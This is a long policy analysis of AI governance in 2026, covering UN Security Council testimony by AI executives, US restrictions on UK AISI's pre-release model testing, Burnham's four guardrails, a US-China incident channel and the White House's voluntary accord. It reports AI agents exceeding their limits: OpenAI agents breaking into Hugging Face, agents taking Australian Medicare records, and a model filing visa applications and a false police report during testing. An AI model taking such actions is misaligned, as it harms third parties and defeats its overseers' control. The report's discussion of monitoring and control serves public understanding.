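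The breach is good evidence that national rules can fail to protect people in other countries. Australia's parliament can pass its own AI laws, but it has no more power than the European authorities to make a laboratory in California stop, and Australian patients whose records were taken have no vote in American elections.

The Medicare case is weaker evidence for a new global institution. Australia could sue OpenAI, keep its products out of the country or make an agreement with Washington. International law also already prohibits states from knowingly letting their territory be used to harm other states. But that rule covers only what a state knows, and during the summer's incidents governments knew less than the companies, which did not always know what their own agents were doing. A country can't defend its hospitals against an attack that nobody has told it about, so the case supports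 the second request in the Finnish-Norwegian call, for shared reporting of incidents, better than the third.

### The Security Council meeting

On Wednesday 23 September the UN Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting. The Council had also discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. It can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them.

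Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He suggested that the Council begin with narrow agreements every country could support, such as the ban on AI-assisted biological weapons from his September essay. He also wanted common standards for testing models, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). A treaty already bans biological weapons however they are made, so a new ban would add little by itself. The tests would matter more, because they could show whether a model can help make such weapons.

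Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions and that governments would have to cooperate, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also said that some of AI developers' statements sounded like the plot of a bad science-fiction film. Trump had made much the same complaint but drawn a different conclusion from it.

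Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the July break-in, was the least alarmed of the executives. He asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he thought that frightening stories lead to bad decisions. He thought the biggest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI, and he recommended open models as part of the answer. Hugging Face's business depends on sharing such models, so he had a commercial interest in this view, but many of the developing countries at the UN would agree with it.

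In Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Bengio said governments "should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race", because the race resulted from the companies' own choices. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe gave this some support. If Anthropic can do that alone, it is less trapped than the employees' July letter implied. But Anthropic would decide how much was necessary, and its promise covered releases rather than systems used internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

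### Whether the testimony changed any state's position

No government seems to have changed its position because of what the executives said that Wednesday, which is unsurprising because ministers usually bring prepared speeches to such meetings. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, opposed a global regulator and said that countries should build their own expertise and share good practice. His tone was milder than in New Delhi, but the policy was the same. Barrot asked for an international framework, as Emmanuel Macron had done in Paris in 2025. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation in emergencies, and Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. Andy Burnham had already announced that plan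 to the General Assembly.

The warnings from company staff earlier in September had more effect, most clearly in Norway. Støre told the news agency NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, his government would have stepped in. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that the warnings had led him to phone leaders in other countries, and mentioned the one from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Five days later, Støre and Stubb launched their call.

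Even so, Norway did not change sides. It had signed the Paris declaration in 2025 and joined the EU's statement welcoming the scientific panel in February. The warnings persuaded Støre to act quickly on something he already favoured. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of the break-ins, which happened in the same few months and which the signatories mention first.

The United States accepted the panel in August 2025 but voted against its members six months later. This change came long before the executives came to New York, and it was the opposite of the one they recommended.

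## Britain between Washington and Europe: access to models and the G20 plan

Britain shares the worries behind the Finnish-Norwegian declaration, which it did not sign, but it depends on American goodwill to study frontier AI. UK AISI tests American models before their public release. Journalists learned in September 2026 that the White House had been restricting those tests, the same week that Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the UN Britain's services as a mediator on AI.

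### What UK AISI gets from the companies

The first task on the AI Security Institute's list is testing leading AI systems before their public release. Developers give AISI's staff access to a new model, and the staff test what it can do, for instance in hacking. In April 2026 they published an evaluation of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it was the first model to complete their 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Such results let officials warn banks and hospitals what to expect before criminals have a similar tool.

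No British law obliges the companies to take part. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the institute has "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers, in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The companies submit their models voluntarily because they value AISI's expertise, mitk.am reports. AISI therefore can't demand a model or delay its release. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and artists' rights, thinks such an institute "has no teeth" and wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. After the Hugging Face break-in, a Commons committee sent the government a letter, available on the UK Parliament site, asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough. By September officials had threatened AI companies with legislation if they were not open about new models,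 according to Hughes.

Such a law would help less than its supporters suggest. Parliament could make testing a condition of doing business in Britain, but that would not cover a model offered only to Americans. If British law required a company to hand over a model that American law forbade it to export, the company would probably leave the British market rather than break American law. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, has an American owner. Britain therefore needs the US government's consent as well as the companies', and it has more to lose from a quarrel than a country that never had early access.

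### Washington restricts access, then restores it

American controls cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. In early July it was still uncertain when allied countries would get Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Supporters of a wider release argued that it was essential to beating China, so the administration's favourite argument can also support sharing the models. AISI can't have gone without Mythos 5 for long, since the institute included it in its July test runs.

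The more serious interruption began on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a small group of approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given it to comparable American organisations but not to AISI. According to TNW, this was the first time a major model had launched without the institute seeing it beforehand. De Zoete told Byrne that Anthropic was not singling out Britain, because nobody outside the United States had access. He also pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

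Politico found a likely explanation later in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and had the same policy for "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In public, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the Americans and the companies.

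The official's reason is sensible. If a new model can find weaknesses in widely used software, the American government will want to repair its own systems before more people have access to the model. But AISI's testers are probably a much smaller danger than the commercial partners who received Mythos 5.1 at its launch. The order of testing also matters, because if American officials finish only a few days before a model goes on sale, AISI could lose most of the value of early access even if no one refuses it access.

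News reports range from calling the White House's action a request to calling it a ban. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story, describes the companies as having to choose between refusing AISI and displeasing the Trump administration. That suggests they had little real freedom to decline the request. After the Pentagon's blacklisting and the June export controls, Anthropic had good reason to comply.

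The White House soon reversed its decision, and on 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before their release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan partly credited King Charles's September meeting, where ministers could talk to technology executives. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

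Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had been blunter in September. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal suggests that access was not about to end, but it does not weaken his main point, since the White House showed that it could interrupt the tests at will.

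### The budgets of the two institutes

Britain allocated £240 million to AISI in 2025, and the institute has about £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million, roughly an eighth as much. So when the White House insists that Americans test a model first, Britain may have to wait for a much smaller institute, though other American agencies may do part of the work. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher, called withholding Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", partly because AISI has more capacity overall, so keeping a model from it makes testing worse for everyone.

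The American institute has a smaller budget than AISI, but it belongs to the government with the legal power to stop a model from leaving the country. Britain's financial lead may not last, because the House of Representatives' draft bill would give the American institute $100 million a year, more than AISI's present budget. In its November budget, the British government set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* does not give AISI's share of this.

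### Burnham's offer to the UN

Burnham spoke to the General Assembly on 22 September, a few hours after Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control" there. In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) called Britain an "honest broker", citing its position as America's closest ally, its deep ties with the EU, its work with China, India and Brazil, and its seat on the Security Council. He promised to put AI at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards".

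Burnham's model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He said governments had agreed on principles and each had then carried them out in its own way. This answers the American complaint about sovereignty well, because Congress would write any American rules and no international inspector would enforce them. But in 2008 banks were failing in the United States and Europe and no important government denied that there was a crisis, whereas Burnham has to begin with a president who calls the danger a hoax. Finance ministries also had regulators with legal power over banks, while few governments have anything similar for frontier AI.

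Britain's neutrality is also open to question. In the same speech, Burnham announced a new partnership with the United States on using AI to defend critical infrastructure and described AISI as working "hand in glove" with the Americans. The principles he wants would give governments "the transparency and access we need", which AISI had just lacked. His office said Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times article *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. This doesn't make him dishonest, since a broker can have interests of his own, but a Chinese diplomat might reasonably ask whether Britain could support a proposal that Washington disliked.

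Some experts think Britain could make use of China's interest in the subject. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, says the two countries have had very close exchanges on technology and cybersecurity in the past. Gina Neff of Cambridge suggests that Britain might win over the Americans by acting as a bridge to Beijing and offering them third-party safety evaluations. Aled Lloyd Owen, who works for a responsible-AI non-profit, told Politico that Burnham's call for cooperation gives Xi Jinping a chance to show how much his approach differs from the US administration's. Lloyd Owen expects other supporters of cooperation to find China's fairly uncontroversial proposals increasingly hard to ignore. But if Britain moved closer to China on AI, Trump would have another reason to call international rules an advantage for China.

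### The declaration Britain did not sign

Burnham welcomed the Finnish-Norwegian initiative in his speech and said Britain's G20 work would bring it together with others, but he did not sign the declaration. According to mitk.am, a person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that it wanted more international cooperation but worried that signing formal agreements now might alienate the White House.

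Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister from Burnham's own party, criticised the decision. Earlier in September he had written to the prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD to call for a treaty on developing superintelligence safely, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He called the countries that signed the declaration Britain's "natural allies". He accepted that the government wanted to stay aligned with the United States partly because of AISI's special access, but he didn't see why that prevented it from signing. He proposed that Britain sign and then offer to broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply the declaration.

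The government's best argument for not signing is that its signature would have achieved little. The declaration binds nobody, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Britain is about to chair the G20, which includes both. If signing carried even a small risk of losing AISI's access to models, or of making Trump dismiss the G20 plan before anyone had written it, Burnham could reasonably decide that a one-page text wasn't worth the risk. Britain could also help the initiative without signing, and in November it promised Norway that it would look for ways to connect their plans.

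But the weakness of the text also supports Jones, because it is hard to believe that Washington would have punished Britain severely for signing it. Australia, Canada and Germany all signed, and they depend on American protection too. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who represents Britain in UN work on AI, also pointed to a risk of staying out, saying there was concern that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain aside in coordinating AI policy if they could.

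The timing offers some support for both sides. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks before the declaration appeared, so keeping close to Washington had not protected AISI. But the White House restored access three weeks after Britain declined to sign, and Narayan's lobbying might have been harder if Britain had signed. Nobody involved has publicly connected the two decisions. Jones's proposal looks slightly better on this evidence, because the government avoided a risk it never showed to be large and gave up some credibility with the countries most likely to support its compact.

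### AISI's letter of 30 November

Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. That day AISI published a letter to him from de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read out its main conclusion, which The Straits Times quotes in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors "remain highly uncertain" but believe that AI could outrun people's ability to supervise and control it if development continues as it is.

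"Highly uncertain" is much weaker than the phrase in the Associated Press report of the hearing, that AISI "is not certain". The directors also wrote "could" and "on the current course", and they gave no probability in that conclusion, so a reader who thinks the danger unlikely could accept all of it. They were firmer about existing safety methods, saying there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Critics could refute that claim by producing such evidence.

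Much of their case concerned the use of AI to build new AI. The business magazine Inc. Russia gives the figures in a summary of the letter. In August, Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents in nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Progress may not have risen as much, because an agent can spend hours on something useless. Anthropic has not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing new models.

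De Zoete and Burnikell think partial automation is dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them. Any mistakes those systems miss may then affect the next generation of models. This argument is more convincing than the usual picture of a machine that suddenly improves itself, because it does not depend on AI ever designing its successors alone.

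They also gave reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power and fresh training data could slow progress, as could AI systems' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the letter's statistics came from the companies' own assessments. AISI depends on the companies for evidence about automated research, much as it does for models, and no independent body has confirmed the most striking numbers.

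ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of hacking task AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, compared with about 5.3 times for doubling every five months. This is strong evidence of rising danger from hackers, but less direct evidence about recursive self-improvement, which also requires good judgement about which research ideas are worth trying.

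The week before AISI wrote the letter, a cyberattack knocked out some services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. According to Enikos's summary of a Politico analysis, Burnham then asked AISI to set out its strongest concerns in time for his appearance before the MPs. A letter written to that brief will naturally contain more about what could go wrong than a balanced review would. But the directors stated their doubts openly, which makes the letter more trustworthy than the brief might suggest.

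Burnham told the committee that the attackers had used AI tools. Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested this, and that the investigation was continuing. Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If he is right, these are cases of people misusing AI and do not show that AI is escaping control. A source told Politico that the attack on the department convinced Burnham the matter was serious. A government official had the impression that he did not care about AI at all when he took office in July.

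### Four guardrails and a compact

Burnham called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails. He and his team were still working on them over the weekend before the Monday hearing, according to Enikos. Checking whether a company was complying would be much easier for some guardrails than for others.

| Guardrail | Whether outsiders could check it |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in | Only partly, since nobody has a reliable test for systems much more capable than today's |
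| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Yes, for incidents that the developers themselves notice |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Yes, because the experts either get enough access or they don't |
| AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and out of the hands of bad actors | Hardly, because it describes a goal |

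Control is the most important of the four, but a government can't ensure it just by requiring it. If AISI is right that nobody knows whether present safety methods will work on much stronger models, a company could sign the promise in good faith and break it by accident. The guardrails on openness and independent checks would do more at first, because companies can act on them now.

None of the four limits the pace of AI development. Burnham spoke of a "dangerous tipping point" and of drawing a "line in the sand", but he didn't say what a company would have to do to cross it. He could have proposed, for example, that no company let AI systems do most of the work of building their successors until outsiders had inspected its controls. Anthropic went further on its own that day. Amodei said the company would delay the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according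 to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Burnham had spoken to him and Demis Hassabis two days earlier.

AISI plans to turn the ideas into draft voluntary standards covering the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management. The part about automated research could fill a gap. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Even with perfect pre-release access, AISI would not know about such models for months and might never test those that are never released.

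Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This would help governments without their own testers, but it could strengthen the suspicion McBride described, that Britain uses early access to American models to build a system for supervising American companies. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, wants Britain to worry less about permission, and told ITPro that it should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

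Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign the guardrails as the "Manchester compact" at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. Liz Kendall, the former technology secretary, said British officials had discussed making AI the centre of the G20 presidency before Burnham became prime minister. Burnham told the MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. At the end of November 2026, the main concern in the letter was an acceleration that might come in 2027, so even a compact signed on schedule could come too late to prevent it.

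### The Miami summit and what stands in the way

Burnham formally takes over the G20 presidency from Trump at a summit in Miami later in December 2026. AISI is due to publish details of its proposed standards before then, so that governments can discuss them. Enikos reports that nobody expects a separate session on AI. Trump has invited Russia, and the war in Ukraine will probably take up most of the leaders' time. British officials hope Burnham will get a chance to speak publicly about AI, and they plan to promote the four guardrails in private meetings.

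Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, expects something very general in Miami, such as a speech. The leaders' representatives, known as sherpas, usually settle the outline of a summit agreement at their first meetings in December or January and at another in March. Britain therefore has about four months to explain what it wants. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thinks the four principles need much more work. A Labour MP told Politico that the plan was a mess and that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain was asking for.

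The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China can prevent an agreement. Some British officials therefore want to proceed in two stages. Countries would first agree on technical standards. Companies are already discussing or developing many of these, and could largely supervise them themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the officials expect the United States, China or both to resist it. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, thinks fully developed technical standards would take years.

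One senior figure told Politico that Britain might need something like a "coalition of the willing", the name for the group of countries supporting Ukraine. The comparison isn't very encouraging, because that coalition has been planning Ukraine's post-war security for nearly two years and has not yet carried out its plans.

The first stage resembles the declaration on voluntary, industry-led measures that the United States signed in New Delhi in February. Trump might well sign something similar in Manchester. To get more, Burnham would have to persuade him to accept independent checks on American companies. The White House took several weeks this autumn to agree that even its closest ally could test those companies' models.

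## Washington's own arrangements with AI companies and China

In the last week of September 2026, while the White House was still restricting Britain's access to new American models, the US government agreed with China to hold talks on AI and signed a safety accord with six American companies. Trump had called the fear of AI a "hoax" earlier that month, but his administration has taken some steps to address the risks.

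### How the talks with China restarted

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, under Joe Biden. At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

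Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue but that they had not seemed particularly interested. Interest grew in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Before Trump's state visit to China in May, the two sides quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

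That was two months before the break-in at Hugging Face and four months before Amodei's essay. The administration seems to have responded more to what a model could already do to banks and government databases than to anyone's estimate of the chance of human extinction.

### The understanding of 25 September

When Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended on September 25, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official summaries, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026".

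The two sides also used different names for the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "Super Intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and the foreign ministry said only that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This sounds like a polite refusal, though it probably matters little in practice.

The leaders' remarks differed more. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. His wording resembles that of the Finnish-Norwegian call, which his government had not signed four days earlier.

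It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told a meeting of the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue now existed. He said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik published this on 11 November, so the two sides probably had not discussed testing by then. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development too.

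### What an incident channel would need

An AI agent that escapes from an American test and attacks a Chinese bank could look like an attack by the American government. A quick message from Washington might prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. The channel could therefore be useful even if neither country slows its AI development.

The two governments would first have to agree on what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings think tank expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company as they broke into Hugging Face, Washington would have had to call Beijing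 under Triolo's rule but probably not under Chan's.

Triolo also says that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, so to fulfill the promise to China, its officials can pass on only what companies choose to tell them.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both reluctant to accept limits. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence between them.

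### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

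The one-page accord describes four layers of control but set no dates. The companies agreed on some dates when they met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them.

| Promise of 29 September | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from hacking into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
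| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The main thing the signatories are known to have done together since September is set deadlines. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The meeting does make failure easier to see, because by January anyone will be able to ask a company to name its auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI may find that promise easy to keep, since they had already admitted outside evaluators by the end of November.

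The promise about hacking is a response to what happened in the summer. It covers models in training as well as those already in use, an advantage over the AI Kill Switch Act and the EU's AI Act, which may not cover unreleased models.

The audits are the accord's weakest part. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither establishes a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company will therefore choose and pay its own auditors, and can presumably replace them. The FRONTIER Act would at least let officials revoke the licence of an auditor who did poor work. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could narrow the differences between audits, but the companies being audited would write them.

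Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but no court can enforce it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States is keeping to self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories left open the possibility that their measures might become law.

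Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which is backed by a law and fines, but it signed an American text on similar subjects that has neither. Its choice shows how much the lack of legal force matters. Microsoft and Amazon did the opposite, so legal risk can't explain every company's choice.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its first case

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Sunday 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Their first task is to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", but they must also study the risks and advise on the government's role.

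Clayton is a lawyer who used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock markets. He has no background in AI research. He has said, "The risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He also said that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it".

According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work. That period ends on about 12 February 2027. The Force's leaders asked the president's council of science advisers to report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The third is new, since CAISI's 2025 instructions did not include loss of control among their examples of risk.

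The Force had already dealt with its first incident. Anthropic told the authorities in October that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website during testing, 19 of them in August. Claude had also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. Nobody processed the applications, and the model did not breach the department's systems, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. The Force's leaders demanded full openness with the public and compensation for those affected. They told all AI companies that reporting incidents was mandatory and that late notification "will not be tolerated".

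They named no penalty or law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its October meeting. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other failures. Like Europe's system, it will miss incidents that companies do not notice. Unless Congress makes its use compulsory, companies could also choose not to report the incidents they do notice.

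Companies may still feel they have little choice. In documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its public statements on AI regulation could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Companies list remote risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that the government plans such actions. But a company the Pentagon has already blacklisted will probably think carefully before ignoring a request from the director of national intelligence.

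This kind of pressure can work quickly, but it is arbitrary, because nobody outside the government can say in advance what a company must do to satisfy the government, and officials could apply the pressure over a company's political opinions as easily as over its security.

### Investigators and prosecutors

Two other federal bodies have stronger legal powers. One is the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law and can compel companies to hand over documents. No one can do that under the accord. Reuters reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

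On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and write guidance on when to prosecute. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the founding memorandum, which is mostly about misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies that break the law. The task force will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force might pursue a gang that uses Claude for fraud, but it has no obvious role when a model does something nobody asked it to do.

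### How this compares with what critics want

The critics want different things, but many of their requests in the summer and autumn of 2026 went further than Washington's arrangements.

| | Washington's arrangements | What critics have asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, apart from existing law | Duties set by law, in Amodei's five principles and the FRONTIER Act |
| Reporting | To company boards and the government | To the public as well, in the FRONTIER Act and Burnham's guardrails |
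| Independent testing | An auditor whom each company chooses, and voluntary federal reviews | Mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, in the Finnish-Norwegian call |
| Who takes part | Six American companies; China in separate talks | Governments in every region, including those without AI laboratories |

The gap in public reporting is wider than it needs to be. Trump's June order gave officials until 1 August to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and they met the deadline. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, but the White House would not publish it. Before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that uninvited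 companies might have to decide whether to take part in reviews they knew little about.

Outsiders need a general description of what the government tests for, and of what happens when a model does badly, to judge whether a favourable review means much. The government has decent reasons to keep some tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test and details of a hacking exercise might help criminals, but those reasons don't apply to a general description.

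The administration has acted faster than Congress. The accord took effect as soon as the executives signed it, and if they keep to the December dates, six large companies will have outside auditors before Congress has passed any law requiring them. If dangerous models arrive in 2027, as Amodei expects, a weak arrangement now may be more useful than a strong law in 2028. Congress could still pass a law with the accord in place, although companies could use the accord to argue that a law is unnecessary.

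### Europe outside the room

No European government or company signed the accord, and the United States and China are the only members of the dialogue. European authorities do not seem to have treated either as a substitute for their own plans. In November the European Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. Burnham's guardrails included independent checks on developers, which suggests he did not think the companies' American auditors were enough.

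European governments have practical reasons for carrying on. The auditors' reports go to the companies' boards, and the accord gives European regulators no right to see them. A third country would get no warning through the incident channel, even if an American AI agent broke into its health service, as happened in Australia. European governments would still benefit if the channel prevented a crisis between the United States and China.

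Britain has a particular reason to be uneasy. Bessent expects to share with China methods for testing models before release, yet the White House spent several weeks that autumn keeping UK AISI from doing such tests. The two decisions don't contradict each other, since sharing methods is much less sensitive than handing over a model, but both show that Washington decides case by case what other countries may learn.

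### A change of course or the same policy

The administration may have changed course under pressure. Sullivan described its team as uninterested in talks until Mythos appeared. By October, Trump's officials were demanding prompt reports of AI incidents and had commissioned a study of whether people can control the models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI risk is a hoax. Public opinion may also have played a part, since most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and an election was five weeks away when the executives signed the accord.

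The other reading is that these arrangements continue the old policy of national control, with partners Washington chooses. In July 2025, the AI Action Plan had already directed CAISI to work with companies to evaluate dangerous models. In May 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security, the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. A hotline with China and a voluntary accord with US companies fit the same pattern, because the president can abandon either at any time. Both are also consistent with Kratsios' rejection of global governance, since neither involves an international body.

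The second reading explains more of the evidence. Every new safety commitment since May leaves the final decision with the White House or the companies, and none gives an outsider the right to delay a model. But that reading doesn't explain the new attention to control, which the administration had little reason to show if it only wanted to win the race. Its officials seem more worried about what AI might do, but no more willing than before to share decisions about it.

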